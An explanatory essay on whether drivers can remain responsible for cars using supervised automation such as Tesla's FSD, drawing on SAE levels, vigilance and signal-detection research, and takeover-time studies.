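# Whether drivers can remain responsible for cars whose software does most of the driving

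## How driving is divided between the person and the software

Supervised automation is software that steers a car and controls its speed while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and corrects the software when needed. Tesla sells the best-known version, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and many of the largest carmakers now sell or plan similar systems. The person is still legally the driver. Unlike ordinary driving, this arrangement raises the question of whether someone can be responsible, morally or legally, for driving that they only watched. The answer depends largely on what the person and the software each do.

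Rohullah Hashimi, a full-time Uber driver, uses FSD in his Tesla Model Y. On one trip through San Francisco, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), the car drove through residential streets and around roadworks on Geary Boulevard, then went up Twin Peaks and parked itself near the top, at Christmas Tree Point. The software handled the steering and speed, while both it and Hashimi had to watch for hazards. The software has to detect lanes, cars and pedestrians to steer among them, but according to Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's safety case to European regulators, the driver must complete that job by supervising the whole road scene. Both respond to hazards too, since the software brakes for the cyclist it detects and Hashimi has to brake for the one it misses. He must also take over if the software fails, and he alone decides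 whether to switch it on.

SAE International (2021), an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels in its J3016 standard, partly to clarify the human driver's role. Level 0 covers warnings and momentary emergency help. At Level 1 the software either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2, which includes Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), it does both. At Level 3 it does all of the driving within set conditions but still needs a person ready to take over. A Level 4 system doesn't need that person within its set conditions, and a Level 5 system would drive anywhere.

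| Part of driving | Level 2 | Level 3, within its conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | Software | Software |
| Watching for hazards | Software in part, the person always | Software |
| Responding to hazards | Software to what it detects, the person to the rest | Software |
| Backup | The person, with or without a warning | The person, after a warning |
| Deciding to switch it on | The person | The person |

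The wording meant for drivers is blunter. According to the SAE chart distributed by PAVE (2026), a US education campaign on automated vehicles, someone using Level 2 features is driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, summarizes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor".

A Level 3 driver is on standby and may look away until the car issues a takeover request, a warning that they must resume driving. Under an earlier edition of the standard (SAE International, 2016), the system would keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. A Level 2 driver supervises the software, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the US carmakers' trade group, expects them to be ready to take control "with or without warning". They therefore have to find the software's errors as well as correct them. An error without a warning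 is called a silent failure, and only a person who is watching can catch it.

The levels describe what designers expect of the person, not how well the software drives or what the person actually does. The joint ISO and SAE standard, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, ties each role to the design of the system, so a driver who stops watching still has the driver's role and is neglecting it. Tesla relies on this in its European filing, arguing that the level is "fundamentally a delineation of responsibility" and that FSD stays at Level 2 however capable it becomes, as long as Tesla intends the driver to supervise. That is a fair reading of the standard, but it also means that the Level 2 label shows only that the maker has given people the job of supervising, and is no evidence that they can do it.

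Systems also differ in their operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and light in which they are designed to work. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, the first Level 3 system certified for US drivers, worked on specific stretches of highway in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph, as Jacobs reported in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. FSD has hardly any such limits. Owners can use it on any type of road, including city streets, according to Tesla's owner guide, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*.

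### What is on the road in late 2026

Tesla had 1.74 million paid FSD customers in the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.04 million a year earlier, according to company figures in Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). About three in four new Tesla buyers in North America take FSD. It is available in around 20 markets, and *Musk sees unsupervised Tesla FSD worldwide in 2027* (2026) reports that the rollout in China began on December 4, on the condition that drivers keep both hands on the wheel. The Dutch vehicle authority, which approved FSD in April, calls it driver assistance and says the driver remains responsible.

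Hashimi, an enthusiast, estimates that he relies on the software about 95% of the time, but the average is surely far lower. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the engineer and safety researcher Koopman (2025) divided the 6.4 billion miles that Tesla had then reported by the roughly 2.9 million US cars with the equipment. The result was about 2,200 miles per car, apparently over the car's whole life. Many of those cars never had the feature activated, so the figure understates use among people who pay for it.

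Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on highways. It passed one billion hands-free miles in the autumn of 2026, five years after its launch, and Ford put more than half a million equipped vehicles on the road in 2025, as Dnistran reported in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. Ford wants the next generation to drive from door to door under supervision, including through traffic lights and four-way stops. Other carmakers have similar plans. In *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else*, Levin lists supervised city or door-to-door systems due from Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Rivian in 2027, and reports that Toyota, Hyundai, Stellantis and Nissan are working on theirs.

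Several carmakers, by contrast, are retreating from Level 3. BMW is dropping its system from the revised 7 Series, and Stellantis shelved its own in 2025. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) attributes the retreat to high cost, weak demand, the narrow conditions in which the systems work, and the manufacturer's liability once the driver may look away. Mercedes-Benz now sells its revised S-Class without Drive Pilot and has given no date for a successor, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, but only for designated areas of Beijing and Chongqing. In October 2026, Xinhua's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026) still described one of them as a fleet, which had driven 150,000 km. As a result, the software that can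 handle the widest range of roads still comes from makers who ask the driver to watch all the time.

Private buyers in a few cities can almost avoid the duty to supervise the software. In November 2026 Tesla invited selected customers to order the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, for $29,990 plus $299 a month. It will drive without supervision, but only in the areas that Tesla's robotaxi service covers, according to *Tesla Cybercab now on sale for personal use in the US* (2026). On December 3 the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, promised sales of "a few" that month but admitted that Tesla had not finished the software an individual owner needs, Levin reported in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*. NHTSA is investigating whether the car meets federal safety standards. Owners of other Teslas can get only the supervised version. Tesla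 expects to switch on unsupervised driving in the first customer cars around the second quarter of 2027, according to Engadget's *Tesla plans to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year* (2026), but Musk has missed such dates before. The Cybercab has no driver to hold responsible, so it doesn't settle whether drivers can remain responsible for the millions of cars that have one.

### What "responsible" can mean

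Tesla tells owners that they are "responsible for the speed and control of your vehicle at all times". "Responsible" can have at least six meanings here, and a good deal of confused argument comes from switching between them. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, distinguish between blameworthiness, accountability (the capacity to understand and explain the behaviour of a system one is part of) and active responsibility (the capacity to meet one's obligations). The argument about cars must also include causation, the duty to pay compensation and criminal guilt.

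Tesla warns in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a chapter of its owner's manual, that the car "can suddenly swerve even when driving conditions appear normal". In a hypothetical crash of this kind, the car swerves on a clear, straight road and hits a cyclist half a second later, while the driver is watching the road.

The software's steering caused the injury, though the driver contributed by switching the system on. The driver had a duty to watch the software and correct it, and was doing so. Blaming the driver seems unfair, because nobody reacts that fast. The driver can describe what they saw, but perhaps only Tesla's engineers can tell the cyclist why the wheel turned. The law can make a driver, an insurer or a manufacturer pay for an injury without finding that anyone behaved badly. A criminal conviction for causing the injury would normally require proof of serious fault,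 and there was no such fault here.

If the driver was using a phone, they broke the duty to watch and deserve blame for that. It is harder to say whether they deserve blame for the injury, since an attentive driver would have hit the cyclist too.

So the sentence in Tesla's guide assigns a duty. Blaming the person for failing in that duty also assumes that they could have done what it required, and neither the guide nor an SAE level establishes that. J3016, the standard that defines the levels, is not even meant to impose requirements on the systems it classifies.

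### The problem and the carmakers' answer

Driving by hand requires constant small corrections, which keep the driver's attention on the road. A driver who looks away for long drifts out of the lane, notices, and looks back. Supervised automation removes that work, but the driver must still watch just as closely. Improving the software makes this harder, because the driver has fewer errors to catch and less reason to expect the next one, and people get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them. Yet the remaining errors may need an instant response. Tesla tells owners "Do not become complacent", but that instruction does little to prevent complacency.

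Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe how people who control intelligent systems can lose the ability to steer them effectively while remaining, on paper, "in-the-loop" or legally liable. If drivers supervising automation are in this position, the law has given them a duty they cannot reliably perform, and blaming them for failing looks unfair. Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, treats the supervisor's ability to intervene effectively as the key to whether such a system is safe at all, and adds that this is "easier said than done".

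Carmakers have a serious reply, and Tesla has made it at greatest length. First, it argues, the driver always keeps control, because pressing the brake or turning the wheel ends the automation at once. Second, a camera checks that the driver is attentive, and the car issues escalating warnings and finally slows to a stop if the driver ignores them. Third, the combination of driver and software works. In its European filing, Tesla reports that cars with FSD engaged had 40 to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than Teslas that people drove by hand with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The figures cover ordinary owners, attentive or not, which counts in Tesla's favour. If drivers were as bad at supervising the software as critics fear, one might expect the collision figures to show it.

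Tesla concedes in the same filing that it could not control for weather, traffic density or time of day, and that the results are associations that don't prove FSD caused the difference. Drivers choose when to switch the software on, and they may well choose the easier miles. Koopman made this objection, among many others, to Tesla's November 2025 safety report, whose headline claim was seven times fewer major collisions. He found that the advantage shrank to about 1.8 times when FSD was compared with Teslas with active safety features, which is the fairer baseline. Tesla had also counted a crash against FSD only if the software was active within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Koopman concluded that the report did not prove whether FSD is safer or more dangerous than driving by hand. The European filing uses the fairer baseline, so that part of his criticism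 doesn't apply to it, but drivers' choice of easier miles could still affect its results. Musk was still using the figure of seven in December 2026, this time comparing FSD with purely manual driving, as Teslarati reported in *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it's still hands-on* (2026).

In its filing, Tesla counts it as a sign of attentive drivers that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes under FSD followed a distraction warning within the previous seven seconds. But the European edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* cautions owners that the monitor may fail to alert an inattentive driver, and that the absence of a warning does not make it safe to disengage. Because the monitor can miss inattentive drivers, the low rate of warnings is not good evidence that drivers were paying attention.

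If the lower crash rates are real, they are a strong reason to let people use the software. But they measure the driver and the software together, and they could be low because the software seldom errs, even if drivers catch few of the errors it does make. Blame concerns the individual crashes those errors cause, and the carmakers' case for blaming the driver rests on the driver's ability to override the software. The brake pedal does work, but whether a person who has had nothing to do for forty minutes will press it in time depends on how long people can stay attentive.

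## Why attention fades when the software drives well

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, began the laboratory study of how well people keep watch over long periods at the request of the Royal Air Force. In the clock test he reported in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and signalled when it occasionally made a double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% within half an hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. The longer people watch for rare events, the fewer they detect, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

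Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline in attention, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the field's first 75 years. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Tesla's advice to owners not to become complacent is a similar appeal.

But a road is more interesting to watch than a dial, the stakes are higher, and drivers can often see trouble building up. So psychologists have studied whether attention also declines in cars that steer themselves.

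### From the clock to the car

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested drivers' attention in a simulated car that drove itself for 40 minutes. The 22 young adults at the wheel passed cars that had stopped at intersections, some safely and some not. The software could not detect the dangerous ones, so the drivers had to press a button whenever they saw one. They detected 30% fewer at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. Their reactions also slowed, and they described the monitoring as difficult and stressful. Greenlee concluded that expecting reliable oversight from a driver is "untenable", but a simulator study of 22 people pressing a button is limited evidence for so broad a claim.

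The same researchers followed this up in 2019 with 60 students and varied how demanding the watching was. The simulated car travelled at 60 mph along a straight road in fog. A stopped car came into view every two or four seconds, depending on the group, and stayed visible for a third of a second. For some groups the cars appeared on alternate sides of the road, and for others on a random side. The students had to report the cars that stuck out 38 cm into the lane, which were about one in 19. Rice University reported that accuracy dropped by 7 to 21% over the 40 minutes. Even in the first ten minutes, the success rate was at best close to 88%. The only clear fall came between the first ten minutes and the second.

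The students had 48 or 96 dangerous cars to spot per hour, each visible only briefly, whereas a driver using good software on real roads may go for weeks without having to correct a serious error. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how many errors a Tesla owner would miss. But the students had handed over their phones and knew exactly what the software could not see, and they still got worse at spotting the dangerous cars within 20 minutes.

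Attention also fades when people drive by hand, but Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2024) found that it declined more steeply with automation. They reported this in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*.

Better evidence comes from real roads. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues (2023), in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, had people drive a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue, both by hand and with the Level 2 system on. They timed the drivers' responses to a test signal over eight successive periods. Performance declined more over time with the automation on. Responses were slowest in the Volvo, and Biondi and colleagues attributed the differences between cars to their interface design. Slow responses to a test signal don't show that a driver would miss a cyclist,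 but testing drivers on real roads answers some of the objections to simulators.

Other studies offer weaker evidence of the same effect. *Mind the road*, a 2025 simulator study with brain recordings, found that drivers' responses to hazards slowed slightly over time under automation and stayed about level when they drove by hand. Neither time nor automation made a significant difference on its own. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reviewed 41 studies with 1,482 participants. In one, an hour-long simulator drive, people using automation responded more slowly than manual drivers only after 40 minutes. In another, they responded faster than manual drivers for the first ten minutes. A short supervised drive may even leave people more alert than a manual one, with their responses slowing later. The time before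 they slow varies too much between experiments to set a safe limit in minutes.

### Boredom, exhaustion or trust

The cause of the decline matters because the remedies conflict. A bored driver needs more to do and an exhausted one needs less.

One explanation for fading attention is boredom, because a supervising driver has so little to do. *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, a simulator study from the Technical University of Munich, treats monotony as a cause in its own right, which can dull people even when they have done no hard work. With nothing to hold their attention, their minds wander. According to *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, the decline in attention differs so much from person to person partly because some people are more prone to mind wandering than others.

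Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in 2008 that keeping watch is hard mental work that uses up people's resources faster than they can restore them.

The 2019 experiment tested the boredom theory against the exhaustion theory. If boredom were to blame, more frequent and less predictable events should have improved detection, but they made it worse. Newton told KTTZ's *Studying the Safety of Self-Driving Cars* that the task's high attentional demands were the cause. The result only partly supports the exhaustion theory, which also predicts that detection will decline more steeply over time under heavier demands. Heavier demands lowered detection across the whole drive but did not make the decline significantly steeper. Even the easier version presented 15 cars a minute, so boredom could still reduce attention on an empty motorway.

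Vasta and Biondi found no overall difference in mental workload between manual and supervised driving, which fits neither theory neatly. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* reports two experiments from 2025 whose results supported both theories and a third, in which people weigh the task against other things they could be doing. According to the 75-year review, no single cause is likely to explain every case. That seems right, because a driver worn out by a busy ring road and one lulled by an empty motorway may miss the same hazard for different reasons.

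Over a longer period, people come to trust a system that has worked well and check it less, which psychologists call automation complacency. In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge described how a machine takes over the operator's job and leaves the operator to monitor it and step in when it fails, while the skills needed for stepping in fade for lack of practice. She drew on Mackworth to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching "a source of information on which very little happens" (quoted in Cabrall, Happee and de Winter, 2016, *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*). Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey added in a 2010 review that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, and that both experts and beginners show it.

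Unlike the vigilance decrement, which develops within a single drive and lessens after a break, complacency can build up over months of trouble-free trips, and a rest doesn't remove its cause. In Rice University's account of the 2019 experiment, DeLucia suggested that the students might have become complacent. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the design, because the simulator's software failed at least eight times in every ten minutes and gave the students no reason to trust it.

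Complacency is easier to see in drivers' eye movements. Vasta and Biondi found that drivers look away from the road more with automation on. In one of the simulator studies they reviewed, glances away from the road grew longer towards the end of the drive, but only with automation on.

Drivers may not notice that they have become less attentive. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a simulator study at Macquarie University in which people rated their awareness of the situation higher when the car drove itself, but travelled further before reacting to hazards. This happened with both foreseeable hazards, such as a car with its indicator on, and sudden ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. The drive covered only about six kilometres, probably too short for time spent monitoring to have reduced their attention much. George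 Nasser, who led the study, thinks that drivers monitor the software less as they come to trust it more.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Rare errors are harder to catch, even for someone who is neither tired nor bored. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, explains why.

Suppose a supervising driver meets a stream of events, such as cyclists ahead, and in a fraction p of them the software has made a dangerous mistake. Each event gives the driver some impression of danger. Place these impressions on a scale where harmless events average −d′/2 and real hazards average +d′/2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages, d′, is the driver's sensitivity, or how well they can tell a hazard from a harmless event. The driver intervenes when the impression is stronger than some threshold c, the criterion. The chance of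 catching a real hazard, known as the hit rate, is then

Φ(d′/2 − c)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

The best criterion depends on how common hazards are. Before looking, the driver faces odds of p to 1 − p that an event is a hazard, and an impression of strength x multiplies those odds by e^(d′x). If a miss and a needless intervention cost the same, the driver should act once the odds pass even, which happens when x exceeds

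c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

A driver with d′ = 3 is good at telling hazards from harmless events. If half of all events were hazards, c would be 0 and the driver would miss about 7% of them. The miss rate rises to about 22% when 1 event in 10 is a hazard, 51% at 1 in 100, and 79% at 1 in 1,000. The driver's eyesight and effort stay the same, but the driver becomes harder to convince as hazards become rarer, which is reasonable because almost every alarming impression then turns out to be harmless.

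The total number of missed hazards still falls. This driver misses about 22 hazards per 1,000 events in the 1-in-10 case, 5 in the 1-in-100 case and fewer than 1 in the 1-in-1,000 case. Better software can therefore lower the crash rate even if the driver catches a smaller share of its mistakes.

Equal costs are unrealistic for crashes, since hitting a cyclist is far worse than braking for nothing. If a miss costs k times as much as a needless intervention, the best criterion becomes

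c = [ln((1 − p)/p) − ln k] / d′

so the worse a miss is, the lower c should be and the sooner the driver should act. The table compares equal costs with k = 100, again for d′ = 3.

| Share of events that are hazards | Hazards missed, equal costs | Hazards missed, k = 100 | Harmless events that prompt an intervention, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 22% | 1% | 24% |
| 1 in 100 | 51% | 7% | 7% |
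| 1 in 1,000 | 79% | 23% | 1% |

Fear of a crash therefore helps a great deal, but drivers are still more likely to miss rarer hazards. To bring the miss rate back down to 7% when only 1 event in 1,000 is a hazard, k would need to be about 1,000, and the driver would then intervene in about 67 harmless events for every real hazard. Few owners would put up with that, because each press of the brake switches the software off.

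People behave much as the equations predict. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed drivers dashcam clips a third of a second long and asked whether each called for an immediate response to avoid a collision. The drivers missed hazards about twice as often when 4% of the clips contained one as when 50% did. The effect tends to grow as targets become even rarer, according to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, a 2026 study of warning sounds.

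The effect also occurs with highly dangerous hazards. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, combined the earlier results with danger ratings from 48 other drivers. When people learned after each clip whether they had been right, they missed even the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often when hazards were rare. The effect was weaker without that feedback. It also shrank when people could correct a hasty answer, so some of the misses were response errors. In one version, telling half of the participants about the effect beforehand made no difference. Because missing a hazard in a clip harms no one, these experiments cannot show how far a real risk of injury would lower the criterion.

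The rarity of targets may also explain part of the decline over time. The psychologist Craig, whose work is described in the 75-year review, examined 30 published studies in 1978 and found that observers tend to expect too many targets at first, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. On this view, observers can see as well as before but have become more reluctant to respond.

Psychologists have argued since 1963 about whether observers miss more signals over time only because they grow more reluctant to respond, or also because they lose sensitivity. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found a loss of sensitivity in most of 138 experimental conditions. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that when observers make almost no false alarms at the start, growing reluctance can look like a loss of sensitivity in the statistics. McCarley and Yamani used a different method in 2021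 and found lost sensitivity, growing reluctance and more lapses, in which people failed to respond at all. The students in Greenlee's 2019 experiment also became less sensitive and more reluctant, but their training may have caused some of the reluctance, because about one car in ten was dangerous in the practice drive, nearly double the share in the drive itself.

### How well the laboratory fits the road

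Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016), in *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, found that the time people had spent looking away from the road made no difference to how often or how quickly they detected imminent hazards. Participants sat in a stationary car and did visual tasks of various lengths that kept their eyes off the road. The researchers then projected a road scene, and participants pressed a button if it contained a hazard. Glaser and colleagues concluded that a hazard straight ahead captures attention automatically, even if the driver has not been following the scene. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that inattention is the whole problem.

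That is encouraging for a driver who looks up in time, and it suggests that an alert that draws the driver's eyes to the road can work. But a silent failure triggers no alert, so a driver who is looking down has no particular reason to look up. The participants also had a scene to judge each time, whereas a driver may watch the road for months without anything going wrong. They only had to press a button, while a real driver must choose a response and carry it out, which takes longer.

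Cabrall and colleagues questioned more broadly whether vigilance research applies to driving. They took 18 features from the most-cited vigilance studies, including rare signals, long duration, monotony and an isolated observer, and looked for them in 69 experimental tasks from 39 publications on driving. Tasks that consisted of ordinary driving, such as holding a lane, had on average 36% of the features, while tasks with an artificial signal or response, such as pressing a button at a tone, had 64%. The reviewers concluded that the vigilance decrement and the published research on driving have little in common, and that it is still unclear what vigilance means on a real road.

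This is a fair warning against applying Mackworth's clock to motorists in general, but it matters less for supervised automation than it might seem. The publications gave too little detail to classify 46% of the driving tasks' features, so only about 18% contradicted the classic pattern. The tasks also came mostly from studies of fatigue, sleep loss and drugs in people who were steering for themselves. Someone who has nothing to steer and is waiting for a rare, unpredictable error is more like Mackworth's observers than those drivers were.

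Peter Hancock, a human factors researcher, goes further and argues that laboratory experiments produce the decrement by imposing artificial monitoring tasks. He has some evidence for this. In 2014 he, Szalma and two colleagues found no decline in a task that moved observers through a realistic three-dimensional scene. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 theoretical review, disputes his view, citing studies of automated driving in which people's detection of critical events did decline over time. Greenlee's experiments are weak evidence against Hancock because their designers modelled them on traditional vigilance tasks, but the on-road results from Biondi and colleagues are stronger.

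Even if Hancock is right, his argument does little to help carmakers. If attention declines because people are made to keep watch, it will also decline in a car that requires its driver to sit and watch.

### What a driver cannot help

Neither urging Mackworth's observers to concentrate nor explaining the effect of rarity to people watching dashcam clips helped. A vision researcher writes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over their tendency to miss rare things. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies researchers tried in laboratory searches, only short periods of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. Jumping spiders' attention declines much as humans' does, and caffeine reduces the decline,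 which suggests a cause more basic than carelessness.

So the loss of sensitivity and the lapses during a long watch are largely involuntary. The growing reluctance to respond probably is too, though this is less clear. A driver could decide to brake whenever in doubt, and the theory recommends something close to that when missing a hazard would be disastrous. No one knows whether people can keep this up through months of needless braking.

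Unlike fading sensitivity, looking away is something a driver can choose not to do. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, a 2026 study of people supervising an automated task, found that abandoning the task and losing vigilance at it produce different eye movements. Trust blurs the distinction somewhat, because it may make each glance away feel a little safer than the last. A driver can slide into long glances without ever deciding to stop supervising, though each glance is still within the driver's control.

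Drivers also have indirect control over the involuntary part. They cannot stay alert for an hour by willpower, but they can stop for a rest, drive by hand for a while, or leave the software off when they are tired. In a 1958 experiment that the 75-year review describes, interruptions of 30 seconds every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. To use this control well, drivers would have to notice that they need it, and the evidence on this is discouraging. The students in the 2019 experiment performed worse on the harder versions of the task but rated them as no more demanding than the easier ones. The Macquarie drivers felt more aware when they were slower to react.

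Effort alone therefore cannot ensure that a driver notices a rare error after forty minutes of watching, so a driver who was trying and missed it has an excuse that a driver who was reading a message does not. Many cases will fall between these two, where the driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else. People rarely decide to start daydreaming, but they can sometimes notice they are doing it and stop.

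## What a driver must do when the software fails, and how long it takes

Suppose a car is steering itself along a motorway behind a van, and the van changes lanes, revealing a stationary car that the software has not detected. The driver has to notice the car, understand that it is not moving, and realise that their own car will not brake. They have to choose between braking and swerving, get their hands and feet to the controls, and brake or steer well enough to miss it. Researchers call this return to active control a takeover. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) defines a driver's ability to take control as having the competence, skill and opportunity to do all this, which includes having enough time.

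### The steps of a takeover

A takeover request, usually a sound, a vibration or a message on the dashboard, helps the driver notice a problem, but in a silent failure the driver has to notice it unaided. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) uses "silent failure" only for malfunctions, not for limits that the maker has declared in the manual, such as an inability to detect objects lying in the lane. The distinction may matter for blame, because an owner could have read about a declared limit, but it makes little difference on the road, since either can arise without a warning.

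A driver who has seen the hazard still has to understand the scene around it. According to *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, when drivers use Level 2 automation with their hands off the wheel, their gaze scatters more widely and they look less at the centre of the road and at safety-critical areas. Such a driver may know there is a van ahead but not whether the next lane is free.

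When the software fails, the driver must realise that the car will not respond, a step that driving by hand never requires. Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and Forcolin (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, studied this step by comparing adaptive cruise control, which normally brakes for the car ahead, with ordinary cruise control, which doesn't. When the adaptive system silently failed to brake, its users braked later than people using the ordinary kind. The researchers modelled this delay in two ways, both based on the idea that a car ahead looms larger as it gets closer and a driver brakes once enough evidence of this has built up. In one model, the evidence builds up more slowly under automation, while in the other, drivers tolerate some looming because they expect the system to deal with it. Both models reproduce the late braking, so it is unclear whether drivers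 are slower to register the danger or are waiting for the car to act.

The driver then has to choose a response, which is harder in traffic because swerving may mean hitting another car. Getting hands to the wheel and feet to the pedals also takes time, especially for someone holding a phone.

Drivers who take over from automation touch the wheel well before they have good control of the car. People who steer by hand see how the car responds to their movements, which helps them predict its path. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* explains that automation removes this signal and leaves drivers less sure where the car is heading. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, add that a driver's eyes normally guide their hands, and that automatic steering breaks this link. They cite an experiment by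 Navarro and colleagues in which people had to avoid an obstacle. Those who took over from automatic steering strayed further sideways and came closer to a collision than those who had been steering all along.

### How long a takeover takes

The time drivers take to resume control varies widely when they aren't rushed. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people used an automated car in a simulator while either reading a newspaper or monitoring the system. The car travelled at 70 mph and prompted them to take over every 30 to 45 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so, during which a car at that speed covers 60 to 800 metres. Reading made their times longer and more variable.

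Nobody in that experiment was in danger, so the longest times partly reflect people's choices. Eriksson and Stanton still conclude from the spread that designers should allow for the full range of drivers, not just the average one. They also warn that short notice in a routine handover, such as seven seconds, can make people swerve or brake harshly. Legislators face the same problem when they set minimum takeover periods for Level 3 cars.

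Most other experiments create more urgency. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. The studies timed people from the takeover request, or from the start of the critical event if there was no request, until they first braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, and averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 75 mph, a car travels 91 metres in 2.72 seconds and 168 metres in 5 seconds.

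The table gives the average differences Zhang and colleagues found across experiments that directly compared two conditions, and the extra distance a car would cover at 75 mph.

| What lengthened the takeover | Added time | Added distance |
|---|---|---|
| A visual alert alone, instead of a sound or vibration | 1.41 s | 47 m |
| More time available before the hazard | 1.35 s | 45 m |
| Holding a device | 1.33 s | 45 m |
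| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s | 40 m |
| A first takeover, compared with a second | 1.00 s | 34 m |
| No takeover request | 0.58 s | 19 m |
| Other traffic | 0.49 s | 16 m |
| A visual task with hands free | 0.29 s | 10 m |

The figures for visual alerts, closed eyes and traffic each rest on five or fewer studies. Age made no clear difference. Alerts that show where the hazard is did not make people respond faster, though they may help them respond better.

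These delays compound. In Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, a Level 3 driver looking at a mounted screen needs 2.15 seconds to take over after an urgent, audible request. Holding the device multiplies that time by 1.26, and having to allow for other road users multiplies it by 1.20, so a driver doing both would need about 3.25 seconds.

An extra second matters because the car keeps moving at full speed until the driver brakes. A car that brakes hard on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 70 metres to stop from 75 mph. Holding a device delays drivers by an average of 1.33 seconds. If one driver stops just short of an obstacle, another who starts braking that much later will hit it at about 60 mph.

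A longer takeover is not always worse, though. Drivers who have time check their mirrors and adjust their position, while some of the fastest responses involve dangerously hard braking or steering. Many of the experiments stopped timing when the driver had turned the wheel two degrees or pressed the brake a tenth of the way down, well before anyone could tell whether the manoeuvre would work.

The table also understates the danger of silent failures. The average response is only about half a second slower without a takeover request, but the averages leave out people who never reacted. The main danger of a silent failure is that the driver may not start to take over.

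Practice probably made drivers respond faster too, because most of the studies tested the same people more than once, whereas an owner may meet a first serious failure after months of smooth driving. But people may respond more slowly in a simulator than on a road, because a simulator can't hurt anyone. Zhang and colleagues decline to say how much notice is safe. Crashes come from the slowest responses, such as those of a driver who is asleep, and averages are a poor guide to these.

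### Two newer experiments

Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025), in *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better During a Level-2 Silent Failure?*, timed drivers' first steering movement after the software failed without warning. Drivers with their hands on the wheel took 3.7 seconds on average, and those with their hands off took 8.5 seconds. At 75 mph, a car would travel 124 metres in the first time and 285 metres in the second. Every hands-on driver acted before the car drifted across the lane boundary. A driver holding the wheel can even correct some steering errors without deciding to. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a user of an early version of Tesla's FSD explains that if the software jerks the wheel while the driver is holding it, the driver's grip switches the software off.

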